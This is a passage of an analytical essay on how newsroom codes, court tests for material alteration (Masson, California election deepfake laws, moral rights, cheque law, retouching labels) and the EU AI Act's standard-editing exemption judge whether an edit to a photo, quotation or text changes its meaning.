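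Process rules also miss harmful changes made with permitted operations, such as the crop of the rally, and they go out of date. The Reuters rule treats the camera's own JPEG as the trustworthy version, but many phones now combine several exposures and sharpen the result before saving a JPEG. Older Reuters guidelines, which Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers* describes, allowed sharpening of up to 300% with a radius of 0.3 pixels. Those settings are for a filter that raises the contrast along edges, so they don't apply to a model that redraws the picture.

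Effect rules don't have this problem, since they also apply to tools that don't exist yet, and they allow harmless edits. But someone has to decide what viewers will think. AP forbids toning that "substantially" alters a scene, and two experienced editors could easily disagree about whether darkening a sky does that. CNTI finds the same vagueness in AI policies, some of which require "proper" or "appropriate" use without defining either word.

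World Press Photo splits the decision between its organisers and its jury. The organisers exclude an entry if the verification process finds that someone added, moved or removed content. If it finds a large change in colour or contrast, the jury discusses the picture and decides. This is probably the best arrangement available, but it requires the original file and a panel of experts, and most newsrooms have neither for a picture that arrives by email.

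### Five altered pictures

Time magazine put O.J. Simpson's police mug shot on its cover in June 1994, after his arrest on murder charges. The cover artist had darkened the picture, including Simpson's skin, and shrunk the police identification number. Newsweek ran the same mug shot without these changes that week, so readers could compare the two. Critics objected that Time had made a Black defendant look more sinister.

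A rule against adding or removing people and objects would not prohibit the darkening of Time's cover photograph. AP's current rule against substantial changes in density and contrast would, as would the NPPA's rule against misrepresenting subjects. Time labelled the picture a photo-illustration inside the magazine, but that is a weak defence. AP lets its staff alter photographs for graphics only if the result is clearly a graphic, and the cover looked like a photograph.

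In 2003, Brian Walski photographed a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians near Basra for the Los Angeles Times, then combined two frames taken moments apart. The soldier's gesture came from one frame and a man carrying a child came from the other. Some people in the background appeared twice, which exposed the composite, and the newspaper fired Walski. Reuters' ban on moving, replicating or adding content would prohibit this composite.

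The composite also breaks an effect rule, if the rule is applied to the right claim. A news photograph shows one moment, and here the soldier appears to be gesturing at the man with the child in a way that neither frame recorded. Someone could still defend the picture by saying that the soldier, the man and the child were all there, and that encounters like this one happened throughout the war. Defences of this kind make editors favour process rules.

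In March 2024, Kensington Palace released a family photo of the Princess of Wales with her three children. AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images soon told their clients to stop using it. Part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve didn't line up, and there were other inconsistencies. The princess apologised the next day and said she sometimes experimented with editing. The Conversation notes that even family portraits of public figures become historical documents, and that the press expects them to be unretouched, though fashion and celebrity outlets are more relaxed.

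The palace didn't publish the unedited picture, so an outsider can't tell whether the princess tidied a cardigan or combined several frames to get everyone smiling at once. The agencies didn't need to know, because the broken sleeve showed that someone had altered the content, which their rules forbid. They couldn't have applied a rule based on the edit's effect, because without the original they couldn't judge how much the edit changed what people understood from the picture at a time when the public was asking about the princess's health.

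The opposite happened with Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents arrested in Minnesota in January 2026 after a protest at a church. The homeland security secretary posted a photo in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The White House then posted an altered version in which she was crying. Anyone could compare the two because the unaltered photo was already public.

The edit replaced her composure with distress, which changed what viewers learned about her, even though most of the scene stayed the same and the picture still showed a real arrest of a real person. The White House isn't a newsroom and hasn't agreed to any of these codes, but a news photographer who made the same edit would have broken World Press Photo's rule against distorting people, AP's rule against altering content and the NPPA's rule against misrepresenting subjects. News agencies have to decide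 how to handle pictures like this one and the palace's, because governments and companies supply many photos that no journalist took. The Online News Association's *Photos and video* lists the handling of such "handout" photos among the questions that a newsroom has to settle for itself.

In November 2026 a reporter at The Free Press, an American news outlet, used ChatGPT to "sharpen" a campaign photo. Because ChatGPT is a generative editor rather than a filter, small details such as a face in the crowd or the lettering on a sign may be guesses, and they will look as crisp as the rest of the photo. The word "sharpen" makes such an edit sound like a routine adjustment.

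World Press Photo's rules exclude this use because they forbid AI tools that enlarge or sharpen an image by introducing new information. AP's ban on using generative AI to add elements also covers it if invented detail counts as an element. Under a pure effect rule, the reporter could reply that the picture showed the same candidate at the same event, and an editor would have to compare every face in the two versions to check. Forbidding the tool is much easier, so a process rule is the better default for generative editing of news pictures, even though it will sometimes reject a faithful output.

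### Quotations

Newsrooms present a quotation as the speaker's actual words, much as they present a news photograph as a record of what was there. AP therefore forbids staff to alter quotations, "even to correct grammatical errors or word usage". If a quotation is ungrammatical or unclear, the reporter may paraphrase it in a way that is "completely true to the original quote". If it is too unclear to paraphrase accurately, the reporter should leave it out.

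AP applies a process rule inside quotation marks and an effect rule outside them. Readers can see which rule applies because the marks separate the speaker's words from the reporter's. Photographs have no such marks, and the closest equivalent is AP's rule that a composite must look like a graphic.

Suppose a witness to a business dispute says, "He'll pay, maybe, I mean, probably Friday." An AI tool that tidies speech might return "He'll probably pay on Friday." That is a natural reading, but the witness may have meant that payment was certain and only the day was in doubt, or may have started with "maybe" and then become more confident. The edit keeps one of these readings and presents it as what the witness said. A reporter who isn't sure can call the witness back, which a transcription tool doesn't do.

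The rule can make speakers look bad, because almost everyone speaks in fragments, which look worse in print than they sound. AJR's *Rules of the Game* (1994) describes an ethics code proposed by the Associated Press Managing Editors, a group of newspaper editors. According to the proposal, there may be "little or no actual harm" in correcting grammar that would confuse readers or make the speaker look foolish, or in avoiding dialect that the story doesn't need. The proposal was humane, particularly toward people who had never spoken to a reporter.

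AP's solution is better because paraphrase spares the speaker embarrassment without claiming to give the exact words. It also avoids the unfairness of correcting a senator's grammar but not a farmer's. US libel law lets writers alter quotations more than AP does, as the Supreme Court's decision in Masson v. New Yorker shows, but an altered quotation can be wrong even when it isn't libelous.

AP's rules for sound follow the same reasoning. Producers may remove pauses and stumbles from an AP correspondent's voice report. They may not make internal edits to a newsmaker's soundbite, and they need a manager's permission even to shorten an overly long pause. Listeners learn nothing about the news from a correspondent's stumble, but they do learn something from a minister's six-second pause before denying a payment, and an audio tool that automatically closes gaps would delete that pause.

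AI tools can now alter a quotation before the reporter starts writing. AP's revised guidelines let journalists use AI for transcription, translation, grammar and spelling, provided that a journalist reviews the output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Many transcription tools leave out fillers and false starts, so a reporter who copies a sentence from such a transcript may publish an altered quotation in good faith. The reporter can detect the change only by checking the quotation against the recording, not by rereading the transcript.

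A grammar tool that runs over a finished story is easier to control. A program can extract everything between quotation marks before and after the edit and flag any difference, even a single letter. This check requires no embedding, AI judge or theory of meaning. It would also flag a corrected misspelling in a quoted speech, but a person can approve that in a few seconds.

Checking a quotation against the speaker's exact words doesn't work for translation, where every word changes. AP requires a faithful translation and suggests noting the language spoken when appropriate. The quotation marks still enclose words the speaker never used, so someone who knows both languages has to judge whether the translation keeps the meaning.

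## Legal tests for a material change

Newsroom rules bind only the people who work under them, but a court may have to settle a dispute between two sides who never agreed on any rule. It may have to decide whether an altered quotation entitles someone to damages, or whether an altered cheque releases someone from a debt. Judges and legislators have therefore developed tests for a material change, meaning one large enough to matter under the law in question.

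To apply any of the five legal tests below, a judge needs to know what to compare with what, whose perspective to take, and how large a difference counts as material. The tests differ on all three points, so an edit can be material under one law but not under another.

### Altered quotations

In 1983 The New Yorker published Janet Malcolm's long profile of Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Malcolm had taped more than 40 hours of interviews and quoted Masson at length. Masson sued for libel, and by the time the case reached the Supreme Court it concerned six passages that didn't match the tapes. Malcolm said some of the quotations came from unrecorded conversations. The Court had to assume that Masson's account was right, because the question was only whether a jury should hear the case.

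The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). A writer who deliberately alters a quotation has not knowingly published a falsehood "unless the alteration results in a material change in the meaning conveyed". The judge compares the published quotation with what the speaker said, as a reasonable reader would understand it. Meaning includes anything conveyed by "the manner or fact of expression", so a change of tone can be material even if the facts stay the same.

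The Court found the change in one of the six passages immaterial. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he took Moussaieff, an abandoned family name, as his middle name because "it sounded better". On the tape, Masson said that he "just liked it" and described the choice as part of a return to his roots. This edit fails the two-way entailment test, since a person can like a name for its history and dislike its sound. The Court reasoned that the article still conveyed the gist, that Masson had taken the old family name as a middle name.

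The other five passages failed the test, including one about a lecture to a group of analysts that Masson had ended by calling psychoanalysis sterile. When Malcolm asked why, Masson conceded on tape that this was "possibly" a gratuitously offensive way to end a paper, but explained that it was true and that "I really believe it". In the profile, the remark was "totally gratuitous" and Masson said, "I don't know why I put it in." The change made him seem to have said something unpopular for no reason, when he had said it out of conviction. An AI tool condensing a rambling transcript could do the same thing by dropping one hedge and one explanation.

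Malcolm altered another passage mainly by cutting it. Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, had urged Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal. According to the tape, Eissler said that silence was the honourable thing, it would save face and the archives might take Masson back in a few years. Masson commented, "Well, he had the wrong man." Malcolm kept the comment but only the first of Eissler's reasons, so Masson appeared to be refusing to do the honourable thing. The Court found this difference material too, although Malcolm had invented almost nothing in the passage.

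Masson had asked for a stricter rule, under which any change beyond correcting grammar or syntax would count as false. The Court rejected it for several reasons. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said. Even with a tape, someone has to choose the punctuation, which can alter the meaning, and a reporter may sensibly correct a speaker who has obviously mixed up two names. An exact quotation can also mislead when it is taken out of context. Above all, the Court could think of no way to separate tidying from other changes "except by reference to the meaning a statement conveys to a reasonable reader", so a judge applying Masson's rule would still have to consider meaning.

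The lower court's test was too lenient. It protected an altered quotation as long as it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. The Supreme Court had used that idea in earlier cases, including one about a reviewer's description of the sound of a pair of loudspeakers. Readers know that a reviewer has to interpret, but they take quotation marks to mean that the writer is not interpreting. The Court therefore thought the test would let journalists attribute to people words they had not said.

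Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, disagreed with the majority's test. The Court had to assume that Malcolm had put words in quotation marks knowing that Masson hadn't said them, and White thought this was a knowing falsehood however little the meaning changed. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". Writers who can't remember the exact words can leave out the quotation marks, which is also AP's advice. White's position is the better rule for writers, but the majority's makes more sense for damages, because a misquotation that doesn't change the meaning has probably not hurt anyone's reputation.

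A material change is also not enough to win a libel case. The quotation must harm the speaker's reputation, and a public figure has to prove that the writer knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Masson eventually lost on that point. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but not reckless enough for libel. This matters for AI editing because carelessness isn't recklessness. If a transcription tool quietly drops "possibly" and the reporter never notices, a misquoted senator may have no claim, however large the change in meaning. (Private citizens usually have less to prove.)

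### Manipulated media before elections

California's AB 730, signed in 2019, deals with altered recordings of political candidates. Metwally's *Manipulated Media* traces it to the spread of deepfakes, realistic recordings faked or altered with software. Under the law's current wording, given in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), a manipulated image or recording has to meet two conditions. It "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic", and it would give that person "a fundamentally different understanding or impression" of its content than the unaltered original would.

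The law applies only in the 60 days before an election, and only to people who act with actual malice and intend to hurt the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. It exempts satire and anything with a notice such as "This video has been manipulated."

The second condition fits how pictures and recordings mislead people. In 2019, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she sounded drunk. The words were hers and the event was real, so transcripts of the original and altered videos would have matched. But a viewer would still get a very different impression of her. Under AB 730's test, that difference counts, while brightening the picture or cleaning up the soundtrack normally would not.

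The test is much harder to apply than to state. *Senate Floor Alert* (2019), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and four other groups, including broadcasters and news publishers, urged senators to vote against the bill. It argued that distributors don't know firsthand whether material is fake and have no basis for deciding how a reasonable person would understand it. Researchers can at least show both versions to groups of viewers and ask what they believe, but a television station can't do that before the evening news and may not have the original.

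A video generated entirely by AI has no original to compare it with. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, avoided that problem by dropping the comparison. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 2839 (Election Advertisements)* (2024), the content only had to pass for an authentic record and be reasonably likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the election result. The law exempted "minor modifications that do not significantly change the perceived contents or meaning", such as changes to brightness or contrast and the removal of background noise. This exemption comes unusually close to defining a meaning-preserving edit. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exemption for standard editing.

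Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, had sued along with other humorists. The law punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which the judge treated as viewpoint discrimination. He also found that California could have protected its elections while restricting less speech.

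Mendez also found the law too vague. One reason, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, was that California couldn't say whether Kohls's own video broke the law. That is a serious failure for a measuring procedure, since the governor had publicly denounced that video.

The position in California at the end of 2026 is mixed:

- AB 730 stands. The legislature had already extended it once, and in September 2026 it extended the law again, to the start of 2031.
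- AB 2655, which required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported, does not. Mendez struck it down in August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports, and California has appealed.
- AB 502, signed on the same day as the extension of AB 730, rewrites the section that AB 2839 had created.

The new version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), covers fakes of candidates that "would be material to a voter's electoral decisions" or to public confidence in the election. It can now cover flattering fakes, which answers the objection about viewpoint. The legislature also cut the period before an election from 120 days to 30, exempted anything a reasonable person would recognise as satire, and kept the exemption for minor modifications. But the law still singles out speech about elections,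 so courts will probably examine it just as strictly. Predicting what will matter to voters is also no easier than predicting what will harm a candidate. AB 730 also singles out candidates and could face a similar challenge.

A political committee in Montana sent out flyers with photos of candidates that it had edited to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Ambarian (2026) reports in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* that state law required disclosures on such material. In September 2026 a federal judge found that the law was probably unconstitutional, but according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, so everyone else in Montana still has to comply.

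Those flyers would be a hard case under California's AB 730. If the flag looks real, voters will believe that the candidate chose to display it, and in some districts that would completely change their view of the candidate. If it looks pasted on, nobody would take the picture as authentic, so the flyer fails the first condition and can be legal even if a more skilful version of the same edit would not be.

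### Harm to the author

Under article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, an author can object to a distortion, mutilation or other modification of a work that would be "prejudicial to his honor or reputation". This is a moral right, which belongs to the author personally and remains even after the author sells the copyright. The test compares the author's original with the version someone else has changed, and it doesn't require a change of meaning.

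The Canadian artist Michael Snow relied on this kind of right in 1982. He had made a flock of sculpted geese for a Toronto shopping centre, and the centre tied red ribbons around their necks for Christmas. The ribbons would not have misled any shopper and were easy to remove. Snow objected that they made the work look ridiculous, and the court ordered the centre to take them off. The judge accepted that the author's opinion carries weight in deciding whether an alteration is prejudicial, if the author reached it reasonably.

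In 1995, an English court was less willing to take the author's word. The Natural History Museum had printed much smaller versions of Bill Tidy's dinosaur cartoons in a book, and Tidy said that this made them look poor. The judge refused to decide for Tidy without a trial, partly because there was no evidence of how the public saw the reduced cartoons. Courts therefore disagree about whose judgment should count, so an edit that appals its author might be acceptable in one country but not another.

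Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies, decided in New York in 1976, is the best-known American case about an edited work. ABC had obtained three half-hour programmes by Monty Python, the British comedy group, and planned to cut about six minutes from each, according to Harvard's *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Co*. In one sketch, a mother pours a bucket of water over the father for saying rude words. ABC's edit removed both the words and the bucket, so the father was dry in one shot and soaked in the next, and viewers who didn't know about the cuts would have blamed the writers.

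Judge Lumbard, writing for the appeals court, agreed that the editing "impairs the integrity of the original work" and ordered a preliminary injunction. American copyright law didn't recognise moral rights, so the court relied on the limits of the licence that Monty Python had given the BBC, and on the argument that ABC would misrepresent Monty Python by presenting the cut programmes as the group's work. A third judge agreed with the result but thought that a notice disowning the edits could cure the misrepresentation. The majority doubted that a few words on the screen would be enough.

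The Supreme Court weakened the misrepresentation argument in 2003, when it narrowed the underlying trademark law in Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox. Congress created a moral right in 1990, but only for certain works of visual art, such as paintings and sculptures. An American novelist who dislikes a publisher's AI edits to a manuscript must usually rely on copyright or the publishing contract.

The article 6bis test catches edits that a check on facts and hedges would approve. Suppose a novel's narrator speaks in short, ungrammatical sentences, and a grammar tool corrects them all before the book goes to print. The plot and characters stay the same, but reviewers will conclude that the author can't write a convincing voice, which is the kind of harm to reputation that article 6bis covers. On the other hand, an edit that seriously misstates a scientific finding but makes the scientist look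 brilliant might not be prejudicial until someone discovers the error.

### Altered contracts and cheques

Who owes how much to whom, and when, matters much more in a cheque than the impression it makes on readers. Section 3-407 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted with small variations, covers changes to cheques and promissory notes. It defines an alteration as an unauthorised change that "purports to modify in any respect the obligation of a party", and it treats unauthorised additions to an incomplete instrument similarly.

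The judge compares the obligations in the document before and after the change. This doesn't require imagining a reasonable reader, although lawyers may still argue about what the words oblige someone to do. The phrase "in any respect" sets a threshold close to zero, so raising a cheque from $100 to $101 is an alteration. Changing the note in the corner from "rent" to "June rent" normally isn't, because it doesn't change what the bank has to pay.

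If someone altered the document fraudulently, the person whose obligation changed generally no longer has to pay, but if the change was innocent, the parties can still enforce the original terms. So if an AI tool accidentally changed "30 days" to "60 days" while tidying a promissory note, the borrower would not get an extra month, as long as someone kept the original. If a bank pays an altered cheque in good faith, the code also lets it rely on the original amount.

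A similar principle applies to ordinary contracts. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, an alteration is material if it would, if it took effect, change a party's legal relations with the person who made the alteration or harm that party's legal relations with someone else. A lawyer could therefore rewrite an entire lease in plain English without making a material change, as long as every duty stayed the same.

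But some near-synonyms differ in legal effect. A tenant who gives notice at the beginning of February could be two days short if the lease requires "thirty days' notice" but on time if it requires "a month's notice". Similarly, "the tenant shall leave in June" could get the tenant evicted, while "the tenant may leave in June" could not. The embeddings of each pair would probably be close together, so a similarity score is a poor guide to whether an edit changes the legal meaning.

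The law used to be stricter. In Pigot's Case, an English decision of 1614, the court stated that a deed became void if the person entitled to enforce it changed even an immaterial word. This was a process rule, like a newsroom's ban on cloning, and it had the same advantage of discouraging any change to the document. Modern courts now largely judge changes by their effects, as the Supreme Court did for quotations.

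### Retouched bodies in advertising

French and Norwegian laws on advertising photographs instead list features of a person's body. An advertiser who changes any of them must add a label telling the viewer.

Since October 2017, commercial photographs of models in France have had to carry the words "Photographie retouchée" if someone has used image-processing software to make the model's figure thinner or thicker. An advertiser who leaves out the label risks a fine of €37,500, which can rise to 30% of the cost of the advertising. Norway's rule took effect in July 2022 and covers changes to the body's shape, size or skin. It requires advertisers, including influencers who post paid advertising, to use an official label.

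Both laws require comparing the listed features in the original picture with the same features in the edited one. Neither requires proof that a viewer formed a false belief, and neither sets a minimum size for the change. This fits their purpose, since legislators were worried about how thousands of pictures of improbable bodies affect young people's idea of a normal one. Any single picture may deceive hardly anyone, so a test like AB 730's would allow nearly all of them.

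In many cases, whether an edit counts depends on which features the law lists. Removing a model's wrinkles triggers the Norwegian rule but not the French rule of 2017, which covers only the figure. A 2023 French law on influencers, as passed, also covered changes to the face and required a separate label for images made by AI. Neither the 2017 rule nor the Norwegian one lists whiter teeth or different hair. They also don't cover a flattering camera angle or the choice of a very thin model, though both can affect viewers in much the same way as an edit.

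A feature list is far easier to automate than a test based on what viewers understand. A program can trace the outline of a body in two pictures and measure the difference at the waist without any data on what viewers believe. But the comparison has to start from a real body. If an AI tool generates the model as well as the clothes, nobody has made a particular person thinner, and the wording of the 2017 French rule fits the picture poorly.

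### One edit under five tests

Suppose a shoe shop prepares a poster two weeks before an election. It shows a candidate for mayor in running clothes, above the words "I'll probably give $500 to the food bank." An employee asks an AI tool to make the poster look more professional. The tool slims the candidate's waist slightly and changes the quotation to "I'll give $500 to the food bank." The employee notices neither change, and the shop prints the poster. The last column of the table gives the likely result if all five laws applied in the same place.

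| Test | Comparison | Whose eyes | Difference that counts | Legal effect | The poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation (Masson) | Published quotation and the speaker's words | A reasonable reader | A material change in meaning | The quotation counts as false, but libel also requires harm and fault | Material, but probably not libel |
| Election media (AB 730) | Altered recording or image and the original | A reasonable viewer or listener | A fundamentally different understanding | The candidate can sue if there was malice and no label | Probably not deceptive |
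| Moral rights (article 6bis) | Altered work and the author's version | The author or the public, depending on the court | Harm to honour or reputation | The author can object | Depends on the photographer |
| Cheques and notes (UCC 3-407) | Obligations before and after | The court | Any change to an obligation | The original terms stand, or fraud releases a party | No alteration |
| Retouched bodies (France and Norway) | Listed features before and after | Nobody's in particular | Any change to a listed feature | The advertiser must add a label | Label needed |

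The missing "probably" matters most under Masson. Omitting it turns an expectation into a promise, which a reasonable reader would understand differently. But most people think better of a candidate who promises money to a food bank, so the change would harm the candidate's reputation only if the money never arrived and voters concluded that the candidate had broken a promise. Even then, the candidate would have to prove that the shop acted knowingly or recklessly.

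AB 730 wouldn't apply to the quotation, because it covers images and recordings, not printed words. The slimmer waist is part of an image, but it would give few voters a fundamentally different understanding of the picture. That could change if the candidate's health were an issue in the campaign. The employee's ignorance would be a defence here too, since the law requires malice.

The photographer's claim depends on their reputation. Someone known for unretouched portraits of athletes could reasonably say that the poster presents a fake under their name. A photographer who retouches advertisements every day would struggle to show that the slimmed waist did them any harm.

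Section 3-407 doesn't apply to the poster because it isn't a cheque or a promissory note. If an edit added the same certainty to a promise of payment in a signed promissory note, the signer might owe $500 as a result.

Only the French and Norwegian rules clearly require the shop to do something, regardless of what the shop intended or what voters believed. Viewers would learn from the label that someone had retouched the picture, but they would learn nothing about the quotation, so they would have no reason to doubt that the candidate had promised the money.

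## The European Union's exemption for standard editing

Courts usually decide whether an edit changed the meaning only after someone complains. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that makes the editing tool has to answer a similar question before the file leaves its software.

### The duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the Act applies to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name. They must mark AI-generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and give people a way to detect the mark. "Manipulated" covers existing content that an AI system has altered, so a real photograph with one AI-generated corner may need a mark.

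The duty has three exceptions. One is for systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The other two concern editing. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider doesn't have to mark an output if the system only assists with standard editing, or if it "does not substantially alter the input data or the semantics thereof".

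Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. A later amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking files, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Files made before August don't need a mark. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

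The Commission adopted the guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the deadline. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the Act, so providers would be unwise to ignore them.

### Meaning, style or intent

Point 90 of the guidelines defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution. This includes small improvements to grammar, readability and format, but not generating new content. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

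Point 91 uses the same three words for the second exception. It treats an alteration as substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its semantics, which is to be assessed case by case, considering factors such as the format and type of media. Under point 92, the exemption applies to each output separately, so a writing assistant that can both correct commas and rewrite whole essays must mark only the rewritten essays.

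The exemption works for only one of the two edits of the drug sentence. It correctly excludes Edit A, which changed the meaning by dropping "may" and "some", even though the edit altered only a few words.

Edit B made the same claim in different words and a different order. Under point 90, a material change of style is enough to require a mark, because the three triggers are joined by "or". But the Commission's example of text that needs a mark is a paraphrase or rewrite that changes "style, structure and meaning". If all three must change, Edit B needs no mark, because it kept the meaning. A provider can't tell from the guidelines which reading an authority would adopt.

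Including style makes some sense, because article 50(2) aims to help people distinguish AI-made content from human work. A reader of a personal essay may want to know that a machine supplied the voice, even if every claim is the author's. But the guidelines also exempt "minor stylistic polishing", provided that it doesn't change the style. Presumably the Commission means that a tool may repair a clumsy phrase but not replace the author's voice. The difference is one of degree, and the guidelines don't say how much change is too much.

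Point 68 excludes very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, from article 50(2). If a tool highlights "may" and suggests "will", its output is arguably a single word, so its provider might not have to mark the result, however much the change strengthens the claim.

### What changed between May and July

The European Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May and took comments until 3 June. The definition of standard editing barely changed in the final version, but the examples did. For text, the draft listed both translations and summaries as needing a mark. The final version exempts translations, still requires a mark on summaries, and adds the examples about polishing and paraphrase.

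The changes for pictures were larger. The last column below applies the newsroom rules on altering photographs.

| Edit to a picture | May draft | July guidelines | News photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning black and white into colour | Mark | Exempt | World Press Photo would probably exclude it as new information |
| Deleting or obscuring the background | Mark | Exempt | AP forbids removing elements and blurring backgrounds |
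| Removing an object | Mark | Mark if it changes meaning and substance | AP, Reuters and World Press Photo forbid it |
| Adding an object | Mark | Mark if it changes meaning and substance | AP, Reuters and World Press Photo forbid it |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new frame | Not listed by name | Exempt | World Press Photo forbids generative fill |
| Removing red-eye | Exempt | Exempt | AP forbids it |
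| Changing a person's body shape | Mark | Mark | World Press Photo forbids distorting people |

In May the Commission mostly listed operations, as a newsroom's process rules do. Adding any object, for example, required a mark. By July it had turned several of these rules into effect rules by adding conditions about meaning. Extreme changes in colour or brightness now need a mark only if they change the meaning, intent and message of the picture.

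The guidelines don't explain the changes, though they acknowledge comments on the draft. One likely reason is that the draft would have required marks that few people would learn anything useful from. A translation service would have had to mark everything it produced, and so would an app that blurs the background of a video call.

### Testing the lists

The exempt list includes "AI-generated translations of text", with no condition about accuracy or anything else. The German sentence "Der Minister soll das Geld genommen haben" means that the minister is said to have taken the money. If an AI translates it as "The minister took the money", it presents a rumour as fact, which changes the author's commitment as badly as Edit A did.

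A summary of the same article would need a mark even if it kept the rumour as a rumour. The Commission could defend this by saying that a translation tries to include everything, while a summary leaves things out. That is a fair reason to treat summaries strictly, but it doesn't justify assuming that translations preserve everything they try to. Transcripts of conversations are also exempt, although a transcription tool that removes a witness's hesitations can also make a claim sound more certain than it was.

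Colourising has a similar problem. A black-and-white photograph doesn't record whether a soldier's coat was grey or brown, so the colour a model adds is a guess. The guess is harmless in a family album, but readers of a history book can use a uniform's colour to tell which army the soldier belonged to. A wrong guess there would be a factual error that no mark reveals.

Colourising also conflicts with the definition in point 90, under which standard editing doesn't generate new content. So does filling in pixels "for aspect ratio adaptation or enhanced clarity". If a tool widens a portrait to fit a banner, it has to generate whatever appears to the left and right of the person. World Press Photo bans this, and its rule is better than the Commission's on this point.

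The oddest overlap is between deleting a background, which is exempt, and removing persons in a way that changes the meaning, which needs a mark. Suppose a photograph shows a minister giving a speech in front of forty protesters, and an AI tool replaces everything behind the minister with plain grey. The provider could classify the same edit either way.

A lawyer could reply that the general definition applies to every example, so deleting the protesters needs a mark because it changes the meaning. A sensible authority would probably agree. But several other entries in the exempt list include a condition such as "without changing the meaning", and the entry about backgrounds doesn't. A provider could reasonably conclude that the omission was deliberate.

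The Commission's list is better than AP's rule in at least one case, because it exempts red-eye removal, a harmless correction that AP forbids. The Commission can be more lenient with edits that rarely mislead anyone, because article 50(2) only requires a mark on an edited picture, whereas a newsroom ban keeps the picture out of the news.

### No score and no threshold

Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a numerical threshold, such as a similarity score, a share of changed words or a size of retouched area, above which a provider must mark the output.

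A limit on changed words or pixels would often catch the wrong edits, such as Edit B instead of Edit A. Companies would also adjust their tools to stay just under the limit. And a number that suits today's tools could be outdated in two years, while a test based on meaning would still apply.

The main objection to "case-specific assessment" is scale. In Masson's case, judges spent years on six passages. The provider of a popular writing tool may handle millions of edits a day, and no person reads them. The provider therefore has to use a program to assess each edit, or decide in advance which features always lead to a mark. A program will contain some threshold anyway, which the company will have chosen and the public may never see. Two companies could then treat the same edit differently and both say they had followed the guidelines.

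A provider can be fined for leaving out a required mark, but the guidelines set no penalty for marking an exempt edit, so the cautious choice is to mark everything edited with a generative feature. If many providers do this, the mark will be a poor indicator of whether an edit mattered.

The Commission was right not to choose a number, but it could have asked providers to publish a set of test edits and show how often their tools fail to mark a change of meaning. An auditor can estimate that rate from a sample. This would have kept the definition flexible and let people compare companies' decisions.

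### Visible labels

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems, to put a visible or audible label on deep fakes and on AI-generated or manipulated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A machine-readable mark from the provider isn't enough, because readers would need special software to find it.

The European Commission is stricter about news pictures here than in its list for providers. Removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor to turn an ordinary picture into a deep fake. But substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image, beyond standard editorial practice, may affect whether people see the image as authentic. Oddly, the grey backdrop behind the minister could therefore be exempt from the hidden mark but still need a visible label, which is the heavier duty, if a newspaper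 printed it.

A publisher can leave the label off a text if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Checking the spelling doesn't count as review. If an AI tool makes a substantive change after an editor approves the article, the exception no longer applies. A newspaper that uses an AI tool to polish articles just before publication therefore has to know whether the tool only moved commas or also changed "may" to "will". The safest solution is to run the tool first and have the editor read the result.

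### What a mark records

Providers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework that independent experts drew up with the Commission's AI Office. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

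Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have done what the Code requires, and they may treat this as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own method, for example by comparing it with the Code step by step. Signing doesn't settle whether a particular paraphrase needs a mark, because the Code deals with how to mark and label content, and the guidelines deal with what falls under the duty.

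The mark can be a watermark hidden in the pixels or the wording, metadata attached to the file, or a fingerprint that the provider stores and compares with later copies. The May draft required a combination of techniques, on the grounds that no single one was good enough. The final guidelines allow one technique if it meets all the legal requirements, which include surviving common alterations. Metadata alone may not meet that last requirement, since a screenshot normally doesn't preserve it.

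The guidelines don't require providers to keep a full history of the changes to a file. A mark can satisfy the law by showing that AI generated or manipulated the file, even if it doesn't show what the AI did.

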